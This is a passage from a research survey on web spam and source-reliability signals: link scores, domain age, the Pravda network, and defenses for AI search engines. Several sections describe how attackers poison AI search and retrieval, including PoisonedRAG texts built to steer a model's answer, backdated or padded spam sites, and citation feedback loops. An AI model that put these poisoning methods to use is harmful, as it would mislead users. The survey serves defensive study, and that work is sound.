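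The test was lenient. The developers could not label 18.5 million pages by hand, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a word like "viagra" or "casino". They picked the seeds with the same word list, which made it easier to find more pages of the same kind.

Anti-TrustRank is weak against a new misleading site because it scores a page by its outgoing links, which the page's owner controls. The owner of thyroidfacts.example can link only to hospitals. The method could still expose the 20 farm pages, but only after someone had identified the kelp article as spam. It can also hurt honest sites, since a company blog that cites one page of invented statistics would pick up some distrust.

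### Combining links with the text of the page

Most early studies of web spam used private data, so their results were hard to compare. *A reference collection for web spam* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) describes WEBSPAM-UK2006 as the first public collection to include both page contents and links. It covers about 11,400 hosts (a host is roughly a website) and 77.9 million pages from the .uk domain. Volunteers spent around five minutes on each host they judged. The final labels were 62% normal, 22% spam and 11% borderline, with the rest unclassifiable.

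The organizers automatically labeled 3,106 hosts as normal, without having volunteers judge them, because their names ended in .ac.uk, .gov.uk, .nhs.uk or a similar restricted suffix. This was sensible, but it means that a large part of the labels came from a provenance signal and that many of the normal examples were official sites, which are easy to tell from spam.

In *Know your Neighbors*, Castillo and colleagues gave a classifier 140 measurements of each host's links and 96 of its text. The link measurements included PageRank, TrustRank and how quickly the number of linking hosts grows with each step away from the host. The text measurements included how many popular search terms a page contains and how well it compresses, which indicates how repetitive the text is.

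| Evidence used | Spam hosts caught | Normal hosts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% |
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% |
| Links and text | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Links, text and predictions for neighboring hosts | 88.4% | 6.3% |

Link-based detection caught more spam than text-based detection but made more mistakes. TrustRank alone would have been a poor filter, because comparing a host's TrustRank with its PageRank wrongly flagged about 25% of normal hosts.

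The method in the last row of the table uses the clustering of spam sites. For most spam hosts, at least 70% of the labeled hosts linking to them were also spam, while for most normal hosts the figure was under 20%. The researchers first ran the classifier on every host, then gave it the average prediction for each host's neighbors as an extra measurement and ran it again. They did this twice.

If 1% of hosts in ordinary searches were spam, about 88% of the hosts that even the best version flagged would be legitimate. A search company could still use the score to lower a host's ranking, because wrongly demoting a legitimate host does less harm than wrongly removing it.

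The results apply least to new sites. The crawler started from pages in a web directory and followed their links, so it could not reach a host that was outside the directory and had no incoming links. A new site also has few neighbors whose predictions could help classify it. The text measurements were already becoming less useful in 2006. The same kind of text classifier had scored far better on an older, private collection, and the researchers concluded that the newer spam looked more like normal text. A language model can now write a kelp article that is neither repetitive nor stuffed with search terms.

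### How links and pages change over time

An honest site usually gains links gradually, but a link farm can appear overnight, so comparing two crawls of the web may help tell them apart. The link growth rate is the number of incoming links a site gained between the crawls, divided by the number it had at the first crawl. The link death rate is the number it lost, divided by that same starting number. Microsoft's patent application *Detecting Web Spam from Changes to Links of Web Sites* describes a classifier trained on such changes.

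Link growth rates are hard to use for young sites. A site with no links at the first crawl has no growth rate, because the formula divides by zero. A site that goes from two links to 22 has grown by 1,000%, which could be the result of a link farm or a mention in a newspaper.

Results are better documented for changes in the pages themselves. Dai, Davison and Qi (2009) studied 3,926 sites, 201 of them spam, from WEBSPAM-UK2007, the successor to the 2006 collection. They used ten dated copies of each site from 2005 to 2007 to measure how much its vocabulary changed. To recognize when a page had changed owners, they trained a separate classifier on 247 examples they labeled by hand.

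A spam classifier that used only sites' current text caught 29% of the spam sites, and 67% of the sites it flagged were spam. With the sites' history added, it caught 44%, and 65% of the sites it flagged were spam. It caught about 89 spam sites instead of 58, but wrongly flagged about 48 legitimate sites instead of 28.

A change of ownership was a weak signal by itself and became useful only in combination with others. It picked out 37% of the spam sites, but only 12% of the sites it flagged were spam, since businesses are sold and domain names change hands for ordinary reasons.

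This kind of evidence complements a registration date because it can expose an old domain with a new owner, which an age rule would accept. But the method can't be used on new domains, because a site that went online last week doesn't have ten copies to compare.

### What is known about Google

For more than 20 years, Google has considered using a site's history. Its patent application *Information Retrieval Based on Historical Data*, published in 2005, covers the date a search engine first found a page, how quickly the page gains links, and the domain's registration. It suggests that people often pay for valuable domains several years in advance, while throwaway domains rarely last more than a year.

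However, the patent also suggests adjusting for the extra time older pages have had to collect links. The adjusted score is *H* = *L*/log(*F* + 2), where *L* is a page's link score and *F* is the time since the page first appeared. If *F* is in days, a brand-new page would get about 8.5 times the adjusted score of a year-old page with the same link score. The patent also notes that a sudden burst of links may be a sign of spam.

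A patent may list many methods that the company never uses, and Google's staff have repeatedly played down the importance of domain age. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, said in 2010 that there was little difference between a domain six months old and one a year old. John Mueller, who deals with website owners for Google, wrote in 2019 that domain age "helps nothing". He also denied that Google had a "sandbox" that holds back new sites.

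In May 2024, search marketers published leaked documentation that listed about 14,000 attributes used in Google's systems. One was called hostAge. According to its description, it stores the earliest date Google saw any page on a host, and Google uses it to "sandbox fresh spam" when serving results. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

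Most of Google's statements about domain age are compatible with the leak, though many people read it as proof that Google had lied. HostAge records when a site was first observed, not when its domain was registered, so a domain registered in 2014 and left unused until last week would count as new. Holding back new sites that already look like spam is also different from rewarding old ones. Mueller's denial of a sandbox is harder to reconcile with the description, unless he meant only that Google does not hold back every new site.

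The documentation is good evidence that Google stored this date and at some point had a use for it. It doesn't include weights or show whether the attribute is still in use, how long a host counts as fresh, or what other warning signs must be present before Google acts. Nobody outside Google appears to have published a test comparing matched pages on old and new hosts with enough domains to be conclusive.

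### What AI search inherits from an ordinary index

When an AI search engine sends its queries to Google or Bing, it gets back results those companies have already filtered and ranked, so it benefits from their link scores and spam detection without having any link data of its own. Rewriting the query does not remove this benefit, because a PageRank-style score is the same for every query. But the score matters less when few pages match. A site with no links can rank first for an invented word because no other page contains it.

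The available studies measure this inheritance only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues found that 38% of the domains in their data appeared in both AI and ordinary search results, while 37% appeared only in AI results. When an AI product and an ordinary engine returned the same domain for a query, that domain was the ordinary engine's top result in 23% of matches on Bing and 15% on Google. With about ten results per page, the share would be roughly 10% if rank made no difference, so the effect is clear for Bing and modest for Google.

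The popularity of cited domains varied across the AI products. The median domain that ChatGPT cited ranked 713th in the Tranco list, close to Google's 746th. The medians for Gemini and Copilot were around 3,800 and 3,900, compared with about 2,400 for Bing, while those for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode fell between Google's and Bing's. These medians exclude domains that Tranco doesn't rank, which made up about half of those each AI product cited.

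Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a domain would appear only in AI results or only in ordinary ones. Popularity was the most useful input, followed by the number of outgoing links. They did not include the number of incoming links, which PageRank and TrustRank depend on, so it remains unknown how much these links affect AI citations after accounting for popularity and search rank. They also assigned an average popularity rank to domains that had none, so the model could learn little about the most obscure sites.

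Link farms have had little success in AI search. Chen and colleagues tested 200 link-farm pages that had reached Google's top 50, so a conventional index does not stop them all. They report that the AI systems blocked 99.96% of these pages, but multiplying their figures for the three phases gives about 99.8%. As with the other pages in that study, many probably dropped out because the systems searched for different words.

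The same researchers also ran a small test of links among their 450 blogs. They connected 50 blogs through a "Useful Links" section and compared them with 50 plain ones. The connected blogs made up a larger share of the retrieved results on three systems and a smaller share on four, so linking your own sites to each other evidently did not help much. The test included no links from independent sites and cannot show whether those would have helped.

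An AI company that builds its own index has to recreate these link and history signals. It can compute link scores from its own crawl or from public crawl data, as the CrediBench project did to study the credibility of websites. History is harder to recreate. If the company began crawling in 2023, no site can have a first-seen date before then, so a 20-year-old medical journal looks the same age as a site launched that year. Web archives and certificate logs can supply some of the missing history.

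When a user pastes in an address, the system opens it without using a search ranking, so the operator would have to build a separate check of the site's link score. Errors in a search ranking can also carry over into the answer. ReliabilityRAG, a proposed defense, treats a page's search rank as a sign of its reliability, so spam that fools the search engine also gets extra weight.

### When AI answers create the links

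Link scores rest on the assumption that people choose what to link to independently of the ranking. This has never been quite true, because people find pages through search engines. AI answers could make it less accurate still, because a writer can copy a claim and its source from an answer without reading the source.

The process could go as follows:

1. An AI search engine cites thyroidfacts.example for a question that no other page answers.
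2. A blogger copies the claim into an article and links to the site as the source.
3. The site's link score rises, because the blog is honest and has some standing of its own.
4. The site ranks higher in ordinary search, so AI systems that use ordinary search find it more often and for more questions.
5. More writers see the claim and link to it.

In the five-site example, the blogger's link raises the trust score of thyroidfacts.example from zero to 0.09. If the encyclopedia also cites it, the score reaches 0.16, not far below the encyclopedia's 0.19. The honest clinic stays at zero. The small example that Gyöngyi and colleagues use to explain TrustRank gives a similar result. A bad page with one link from a good page scores 0.13, slightly more than one of the good pages, while a good page that nobody links to scores zero.

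Some evidence supports the early steps. Planted pages have received AI citations within days, and some outside sites have linked to invented statistics, as happened with stateglobe.com. The rise in link score follows from the formula. The fourth step is the weakest, because search engines use much more than links. No study has yet followed one false page through the whole loop.

TrustRank has no defense against this, because the links come from honest sites whose owners were not paid to add them, so they do not resemble a link farm. A sudden increase in links might show up in growth rates, but a good new source would show the same pattern.

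Unlike ordinary search engines in 2004, AI companies can record which pages their systems cited and when. A company could give less weight to links that appeared after it first cited a page, especially if the linking article repeats the wording of an AI answer. It would then mainly count links that people added without its help. The new clinic would lose some deserved credit under this rule, and a company would fail to discount links that came from a competitor's answers, because it would see only its own citations.

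## Whether domain records can identify unreliable news sites

Phishers constantly need new domains, but the publisher of an unreliable news site can keep the same one for decades, and security tools seldom interfere. Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about phishing and malware, flagged only two of the 2,672 sites in CRED-1, Loth and colleagues' dataset of mostly unreliable news and information sites.

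Several teams have trained classifiers to recognize unreliable news sites from registration, certificate and hosting records, and the classifiers did very well on test data. When one team tried its classifier on live domains, about 19 of every 20 sites it flagged as disinformation were not. Domain records seem more useful for linking sites to a common operator than for identifying whether a site publishes falsehoods.

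### From the laboratory to live domains

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, wanted to find disinformation sites before they published anything. They defined these as sites that look like political news outlets but ignore the norms of professional journalism. They collected 551 disinformation sites, 553 authentic news sites and 555 other sites, and trained a classifier on 33 features. The numbers in brackets rank the features by importance to the classifier, with 1 the most important.

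| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Domain (18) | News-related word in the name (1), length of the name (3), the word "news" (8), hidden registrant (9), registrar (11), name server's domain (14) and network (16), registrant's organization (17) and country (19), **domain age (21)**, time from registration to expiry (22), time left before expiry (23), time since last update (25), name server's country (27), novelty ending such as .xyz (29), digit (30) or hyphen (31) in the name, whether the name has a network address (32) |
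| Certificate (9) | Number of domains covered (2), wildcard entry (7), expired (10), present at all (12), self-signed (13), type of identity check (18), issuer (24), issuer's country (26), lifetime (28) |
| Hosting (6) | WordPress plugins (4), hosting network (5), use of WordPress (6), WordPress theme (15), country (20), whether the site is online (33) |

Domain age ranked 21st. This may slightly understate its value, because it overlaps with the two expiry features and the measured importance would be split among the three. But the paper describes the time from registration to expiry as one of the most predictive features, which is hard to reconcile with that feature's rank of 22nd.

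The top feature does little to separate true news from false. Authentic and disinformation sites both often use words such as "herald" and "chronicle" in their names, so the feature mainly separates news sites from everything else.

In laboratory tests, the classifier gave a randomly chosen disinformation site a higher score than a randomly chosen other site about 95% of the time. Domain features accounted for most of this performance, and certificate features added little.

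The team then ran the system for five days on 1.3 million sites found through new registrations, new certificates, and links on Twitter and Reddit. They checked 100 of the sites that the classifier had labeled as disinformation by hand and found that only five were. The team did find two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

Base rates explain much of the drop. A third of the sites in the laboratory data were disinformation, but hardly any sites on the live web are. The classifier may also have learned to recognize abandoned sites, because about two-thirds of the disinformation sites in its training data had already gone offline, while all the news sites were still running. Hounsel and colleagues rebuilt the dead sites' records from archives, but an expired certificate was the classifier's tenth most important feature.

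Hounsel and colleagues considered 5% precision good enough for practical use, because a person can discard false alarms quickly. That is reasonable for a social media company with a team of moderators. An AI search engine has to answer within seconds, and if it removed every site their classifier flagged, it would lose 19 harmless sites for each disinformation site.

The domain ages look faulty in *FNDaaS* (Papadopoulos and Markatos, 2022), a later study that seems to give domain age a much bigger role. It compared 637 fake and 1,183 real news sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that grades news outlets. The median domain age was 0 days for the fake sites and 6,197 days, or about 17 years, for the real ones. But the median fake site had kept the same network address for 815 days, which is impossible for a domain registered that day. The zeros probably stand for missing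 records.

Without the eight features based on DNS and network-address records, the chance that the study's classifier ranked a fake site above a real one fell from about 97% to 87%. Problems with the data weaken this evidence for domain records. The classifier may simply have learned that sites with missing dates tended to be fake, a pattern that could come from gaps in one data provider's coverage.

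Papadopoulos and Markatos also tried the classifier on 100 sites that MBFC had just rated. It flagged 19 as fake, and 14 of them were. This is far better than five in 100, but MBFC chooses which sites to rate, so fake sites were much more common in this sample than on the web. The classifier also picked out a cluster of similar sites whose names start with a US state and end in "catholictribune.com".

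### How old unreliable news sites are

CRED-1 combines two lists of poorly rated sites: OpenSources, which dates from 2016, and Iffy.news, which draws on MBFC's ratings. Half of the sites have a "mixed" record, and most of the rest are labeled "unreliable", "fake" or "conspiracy". Among the domains with a known registration date, the median age was 14.0 years and the youngest was 0.9 years. Loth and colleagues conclude that domain age is not a strong sign of misinformation.

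They give it a correspondingly small part in their credibility score:

*S* = 0.50*c* + 0.15*i* + 0.15*f* + 0.05*t* + 0.05*a* + *wc*

Here *c* is the score for the site's category, from 0 for "fake" to 1 for "reliable", and *i* is its Iffy.news score. *f* falls as fact-checkers review more claims from the site, and *t* rises with its popularity. *a* is the domain's age in years divided by 20, capped at 1. When a signal is missing, *w* adds that signal's weight to the weight of the category score. The printed weights total only 0.90 when every signal is available, so the formula may contain a mistake.

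In Loth and colleagues' scoring, a 20-year-old domain scores 0.05 more than a new one, and age beyond 20 years adds nothing. Changing a site's label from "fake" to "mixed" adds at least 0.25. They chose these weights rather than estimating them from data, so the low weight on age is not further evidence that age is uninformative.

The median age of 14 years does not show whether domain age can identify unreliable sites either, because only eight of the 2,672 sites are in the "reliable" category, too few for a useful comparison. If reliable news sites were typically 25 years old, an age of 14 years would be a modest warning sign.

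An earlier study has the missing comparison group. Mazzeo, Rapisarda and Giuffrida (2021), in *Detection of fake news on CoViD-19 on Web Search Engines*, collected about 3,350 search results on COVID-19 from the first seven months of 2020 and labeled each reliable or misleading. They looked up when the Wayback Machine first archived each site. The median year was 2011 for the 265 sites with misleading items and 2004 for the 1,865 sites with reliable ones.

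The misleading sites were about seven years younger than the reliable ones, but the two groups' ages overlapped heavily. The middle 80% of the misleading sites first appeared between 1998 and 2019, and the middle 80% of the reliable ones between 1996 and 2017.

A search engine that flagged every site first archived in 2017 or later would have flagged about a tenth of the reliable sites, or roughly 187. It would have flagged at most half of the misleading ones, or about 132, because their median year of first archiving was 2011. Most of the flagged sites would therefore have been reliable, even though the researchers had chosen some of their search terms to match known conspiracy theories.

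The gap between independent sites may be wider than these figures suggest. Nearly 9% of the misleading links contained the name of a social network such as Facebook or Twitter, compared with 1% of the reliable links. Those platforms have old domains, which make the misleading group look older.

CRED-1 also favors sites that lasted. *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2021) used archived pages to follow 283 sites that OpenSources had labeled as fake. The median site offered news for only two years. The number of active sites rose sharply around the 2016 US election, and most of them later shut down. Hounsel and colleagues likewise found that 76% of the 758 disinformation sites on their initial list were inactive.

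If the owner of a dead site lets the registration lapse, a lookup in 2026 returns either no date or the date when somebody else registered the name. Short-lived sites are therefore likely to be missing from the age figures or to have the wrong age. New sites are also missing because raters need time to notice them, which is probably why the youngest domain in CRED-1 was already 11 months old.

Loth and colleagues also measured domain age in February 2026, which may be years after a site published its most influential stories. A domain registered in June 2016 to exploit the US election would have been about five months old on election day but nearly ten years old in CRED-1.

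Correcting for this would make age more useful for some sites, but not for most of those in the dataset. The median age is 14.0 years, so half of the domains with known dates existed by about February 2012 and were at least four years and nine months old at the 2016 election. No ordinary cutoff for new domains would have flagged them then or since. Loth and colleagues are right that an age rule would miss the established outlets on such lists, but their data cannot show how such a rule would perform against sites that appear for one election and then vanish.

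### What links and page text add

Links from other sites do not clearly identify unreliable news sites either. The median fake-news site studied by Chalkiadakis and colleagues had links from 307 other domains, compared with 41,300 for the median real one. But they chose the real sites from a list of the most popular news sites. Links from 307 domains would be a lot for a small local newspaper, and many sites in the TrustRank study had none.

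*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested links and page text on a much larger scale. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public web archive, to build a map of the web for each month from October to December 2024. Each map has 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links.

They set the models two tasks. The first was to predict a credibility score between 0 and 1, taken from a combination of six expert ratings, for each of 11,520 news domains. The second was to sort 662,575 domains of all kinds into reliable and unreliable. The table shows the best model of each type for December 2024.

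| Evidence used | Average error, news ratings | Accuracy, reliable or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every site) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Links only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

Text was more useful than links in both tasks, and combining them worked better than using either alone. On the news ratings, the best model reduced the average error by 36% compared with giving every site the average score. A typical prediction for a site that experts rated 0.60 would still be off by about 0.11 in either direction. An AI search engine could use such a score to choose between two similar sources, but excluding a site because of it would be risky.

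About 98% of the labels in the second task come from phishing datasets, so its results are less impressive than they look. Kondrup and colleagues therefore trained separate models on single categories and tested them on the full mixture. The model trained on misinformation sites was right only 47.1% of the time, no better than chance. One trained on a general list of sources, apparently Wikipedia's, reached 66.0%. That list is slightly smaller than the misinformation list, so a shortage of examples does not fully explain the misinformation model's low accuracy.

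This is the most direct evidence available on whether phishing sites and misleading news sites share the same signals, and it suggests that they mostly don't. The reverse test, training on phishing and testing on misleading news, would be more useful for AI search because developers have far more phishing examples to train on. A model trained only on phishing data reached 76.4%, but its test set was also nearly all phishing, so the result is almost no help in predicting how well the model would recognize a misleading news site.

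Links were also unreliable over time. A links-only model trained on the October data was 73.0% accurate in October and 47.5% in November. With text added, accuracy barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.2%. Only about 19% of links appeared in all three months, so a model could easily learn patterns that soon disappeared. The links-only model also started with random numbers for each domain, which may have contributed to the drop.

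CrediBench is of little use for assessing new sites. By default, Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links, reasoning that people are less likely to need them in a search. The data would therefore not have included the invented site thyroidfacts.example. Yesilyurt's site of made-up statistics also had no incoming links when it went online, and ChatGPT later repeated its figures.

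### Judging a new site by its articles

A new site without links or a reputation may still have articles to assess. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tested a system that rates a site from its articles without being given the site's name. It works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, labels each article for factual accuracy, political bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. To judge accuracy, it compares the article with evidence from a Google search.
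2. Each article receives a weight of 1/(*r* − *y* + 1), where *r* is the year of the site's newest article and *y* is the year of the article in question. An article from the newest year has a weight of 1, and one from the year before has a weight of ½.
3. The system adds up the weights for each label and divides by the total. This gives, for example, the share of the site's recent output that is factual.
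4. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests, uses these shares to rate the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

On 300 sites, split equally between the three ratings, the system agreed with MBFC 88.4% of the time, or 83.4% without the time weights. GPT-5.5, given a site's name and up to five of its articles, agreed with MBFC 58.9% of the time.

The decision tree relied mainly on the share of factual articles and the share without propaganda. A popularity rank based on incoming links added almost nothing to these measures, at least for matching MBFC's ratings, and page design added nothing. The researchers did not include registration dates, so they could not test whether domain age would help.

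They then tested the system on 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release, including 30 sites that did not exist before then. It rated 55 correctly, but with so few sites, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 82% to 96%. The paper does not report accuracy separately for the 30 new sites. Even so, the overall accuracy is better than any result from domain records on sites without a history.

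However, the system needs enough articles from each site. In the 300-site test, it made no mistakes on sites with at least eight articles but several on sites with fewer. The dataset's only Fox News article was neutral and accurate, so the system gave the outlet a high rating, whereas MBFC gives it a low one. Another site had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article made up 71% of the total weight, and a single mistake about it changed the site's rating.

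An attacker could exploit both weaknesses. The owner of thyroidfacts.example could use a language model to write 50 accurate articles on other health topics in minutes and publish them alongside the false kelp article. The owner could also backdate the kelp article by ten years to reduce its weight. If the article were about an invented treatment, a Google search would find no independent evidence to check it against.

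Eldifrawi and colleagues also asked language models to rate unfamiliar sites directly, and the models often filled the gaps with guesses or inventions:

- MBFC rates gooddaytemple.com as low in credibility. Llama 3.3 also rated it low, but only because it knew nothing about the site. Gemma 3, a Google model, rated it medium and described a charity in California with four stars from an organization that evaluates charities. The researchers found this description to be false.
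- MBFC rates Quantisophy as low. Gemma 3 rated it high and credited its supposed owner with a doctorate in theoretical physics and a career in banking.
- MBFC rates witneygazette.com as high. Llama 3.3 rated it medium because the name suggested a small local newspaper, which the researchers say was also a wrong assumption.

These are a few selected examples, so they do not show how often models invent such details. In a larger test, Kondrup and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the names of news domains. It declined to rate about a fifth of them, and its average error was 0.162, hardly better than the 0.167 from giving every site the same score. With web search, its error fell only to 0.158.

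A language model's assessment of a site is a poor substitute for missing domain records. When the model has no information about the site, it may rely on the domain name, which the attacker chooses.

### The Pravda network

The largest well-documented network of recent news domains is the pro-Russian Pravda network. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traces 193 sites to it. They copy material from Russian news agencies, pro-Russian Telegram channels and local institutions, and write nothing of their own. VIGINUM dates the sites in three groups:

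- 147 sites aimed at Russian and Ukrainian towns and regions, with creation dates from 2013 to 2023.
- 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, created between April and December 2022, after the invasion.
- Five sites for Western countries. The operators registered four of them, including pravda-fr.com, on 24 June 2023, and pravda-de.com on 22 February 2023.

An age rule would have had mixed success even against the newest group. The German site published its first article 121 days after registration, so a 30-day or 90-day rule would have flagged none of its articles. The French site topped Google's results for the query "leader palestine syndicate" on 20 October 2023, when its domain was 118 days old. A 180-day rule would have flagged it on that date, but no longer by the time VIGINUM published its report the following February.

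The French site did not rank well for general searches such as "France Ukraine". It reached the top only for narrow queries about current events, where it presumably had less competition. AI search engines similarly cited planted pages when no other source covered the topic.

The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024), a report by a group of European fact-checkers, found that new Pravda sites for at least 28 countries went live between 20 and 26 March 2024. If the operators registered the domains at about the same time, a 30-day rule would have stopped flagging them by the end of April, but a 90-day rule would still have flagged them during the European elections in early June.

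EDMO also found that the operators had registered the Pravda domains for one year, except the German one, which they registered for two. A one-year registration from February 2023 would have expired before the elections, so EDMO suspects that the operators chose the registration periods with the elections in mind. One-year registrations are too common among ordinary owners to be much of a warning by themselves.

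Registration times can connect sites long after their domains are no longer new. In VIGINUM's list, four Ukrainian news domains have creation times within about two minutes of each other on 1 April 2013, and at least 15 others date from 11 May 2013. An age rule applied today would treat all of these domains as well established. A batch detector could still flag them as probably the work of one operator. It could combine the registration times with the evidence VIGINUM used, including shared servers, page templates and site icons.

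An AI search engine that found the same claim on six Pravda sites could then count them as one source. But newspaper groups also run many local sites from the same servers, and some of the older sites VIGINUM identified mostly carried harmless news about sports and festivals.

Registration dates have since become less useful. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, describes efforts to consolidate the network under one domain, news-pravda.com. By early 2025, the network was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. A site for a new country therefore starts with the age of the existing domain.

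### Imitations of news brands

Sites that copy a well-known news outlet are a better target for age checks, because the real outlet's registration date provides something to compare with. Mazzeo and colleagues give four examples:

| Imitation | Registered | Real site | Registered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cnn-trending.com | 2017 | cnn.com | 1993 | 24 years |
| fox-news24.com | 2018 | foxnews.com | 1995 | 23 years |
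| abcnews.com.co | 2016 | abcnews.com | 1995 | 21 years |
| ilfattoquotidaino.it | 2016 | ilfattoquotidiano.it | 2009 | 7 years |

By mid-2020, all four imitations were well over a year old, so even a 12-month rule would have accepted them. But the age difference between an imitation and the real site stays the same as long as both keep their registrations. An AI search engine that recognized "abcnews" in a domain name could compare the two registration dates and prefer the older domain, as it could with the shoe shop clones in the audits.

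The researchers picked these examples to make a point, so the examples cannot show how often the comparison would work. The comparison would also wrongly flag a real outlet that launches or moves to a new domain, unless the system checked for a link from the outlet's old site. It would not catch piter-news.net, a Pravda network site from 2013 that has an ordinary local name and does not copy any particular newspaper.

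## Experiments that give AI systems information about source reliability

Researchers have built several defenses that help AI search engines take a source's reliability into account, and some work well in the laboratory. Most judge reliability by search rank or by agreement between sources. Luo and colleagues built one that uses domain age as one of 15 inputs, and it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the legitimate links in its test.

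### Four places to use domain age

Suppose thyroidfacts.example is ten days old when a user asks the kelp question, and its owner has also posted the false claim on a blogging platform. A search returns five pages:

| Search rank | Source | Domain age | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | 25 years | No |
| 2 | thyroidfacts.example | 10 days | Yes |
| 3 | Encyclopedia | 24 years | No |
| 4 | New clinic | 12 days | No |
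| 5 | Post on a blogging platform | 20 years | Yes |

The system could use domain age in four places:

1. Before retrieval, it could exclude every domain less than 30 days old. The model would then read the hospital, the encyclopedia and the blog post. This removes thyroidfacts.example but also the honest clinic, and the attacker's post gets through because the platform is old.
2. When re-ranking the results, it could move new domains to the bottom. The order becomes hospital, encyclopedia, blog post, thyroidfacts.example, clinic. If the model reads only the top three, the outcome is the same as with exclusion.
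3. When combining the passages, it could count new domains for less. With a weight of 1 for an old domain and 0.2 for a new one, "no" gets 2.2 and "yes" gets 1.2. The share of the weight behind "no" rises from 60% to 65%.
4. In the prompt, it could put a note next to each passage, such as "domain registered 10 days ago", and leave the decision to the model.

Excluding new domains before retrieval requires a registration date for every domain in the index, so it mainly suits companies that run their own index. A system that sends its queries to Google can instead drop new domains from the results it gets back.

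The choice matters most when there is only one source, because planted pages have done best on topics like this. If a user asks about an invented treatment that only thyroidfacts.example describes, exclusion leaves the system with nothing to read. Re-ranking has no effect on a single page, and neither does weighting if the system divides each weight by the total, since the only page then gets all the weight. A note in the prompt would still let the model tell the user that its only source is ten days old.

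### A detector that uses domain age

The defense by Luo and colleagues runs after the AI search engine has written its answer. An agent (a language model that can call other programs) sends each link in the answer to a URL detector, then rewrites the answer with warnings. The detector is an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs include the domain's age, the time left before the registration expires, the length of the URL, and whether the page disables right-clicking.

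In the first version of the paper, the agent reduced the number of high-risk answers from 70 to 12, or about 83%. The paper also states that the defense labeled 34.42% of benign URLs as malicious, but that figure is 368 out of all 1,069 URLs, including the malicious ones, so the share of benign URLs flagged must have been higher.

In new tests for a revised version of the paper, the researchers took 46 answers that contained malicious links without a warning and checked 204 links from them, 83 of which were malicious. They compared the XGBoost detector with two that use language models. PhishLLM identifies the brand a page seems to belong to and whether the page asks for passwords. HtmlLLM gives the page's address and code to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

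| Detector | Malicious links caught, of 83 | Legitimate links wrongly flagged, of 121 | Answers given a warning, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, using domain age | 83 | 83 (69%) | 46 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 | 13 (11%) | 36 |
| PhishLLM | 2 | 7 (6%) | 12 |
| None, written instructions only | – | – | 17 |

The XGBoost detector achieved its perfect score by flagging 166 of the 204 links. Half of the flagged links were malicious, compared with 41% of the whole set, so the detector did only slightly better than flagging every link. In ordinary searches, where malicious domains are far rarer, nearly all of its warnings would be false alarms.

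The version presented at USENIX Security, *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), reports that the defense reduces the available information by about 10.7%, which matches HtmlLLM's 13 false alarms out of 121. This version does not describe the detector that uses domain age.

The training data may explain many of the false alarms. The researchers trained XGBoost on 5,000 phishing addresses from PhishTank, a public database, and 5,000 legitimate ones from a collection published in 2016. If they looked up the domains' ages when they trained the classifier, most of the legitimate domains would have been at least eight years old. The classifier would have seen hardly any young legitimate domains and could have learned to treat a domain's youth as a sign of phishing.

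The paper does not report how the detector performs without domain age, so readers can't tell whether age improved detection or caused most of the errors. Retraining the detector on recent legitimate sites of all ages, once with the age feature and once without, would be an easy way to find out.

### How ReliabilityRAG picks a consistent set of sources

Most research on defending retrieval-augmented systems doesn't involve domains, because the standard attack adds malicious texts directly to a system's document store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack. Each text has two parts. The first makes the retriever select the text, and can just repeat the question the user is expected to ask. The second is written by a language model to make a system that reads it give the attacker's answer. With five such texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded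 about 90% of the time. These texts have no registration date or incoming links, so tests built on this attack cannot measure whether those signals help.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, come closer to the situation of an AI search engine. Their defense assumes that an attacker can get a few pages into the search results but will find the top positions harder to reach. It works as follows:

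1. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved document. The system drops any document that produces "I don't know".
2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
3. The system draws a graph with one point per document, and joins two points if that probability is above 50%.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie for largest, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
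5. The language model writes the final answer from that set alone.

In the kelp example, the three "no" pages each contradict both "yes" pages, so the largest consistent set is the hospital, the encyclopedia and the clinic. The method does better here than a 30-day rule because it keeps the honest new clinic and removes the attacker's post on the old platform.

If the clinic's page were missing, the two sides would tie at two pages each. The system would choose the hospital and the encyclopedia because the hospital ranks first. If thyroidfacts.example ranked first, the system would choose the attacker's side instead.

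Rank matters only when the sets are the same size. With two more posts, the attacker's posts would outnumber the three honest pages regardless of rank. The same limit would apply to domain age if a company used it instead of search rank in this version of the method.

The method also takes more computation than answering normally. For ten documents, the language model produces one answer per document and then a final answer, and the smaller model compares 45 pairs. Finding the largest set adds little time for up to about 20 documents, since a computer can check all roughly one million possible sets in milliseconds.

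### What the guarantee requires

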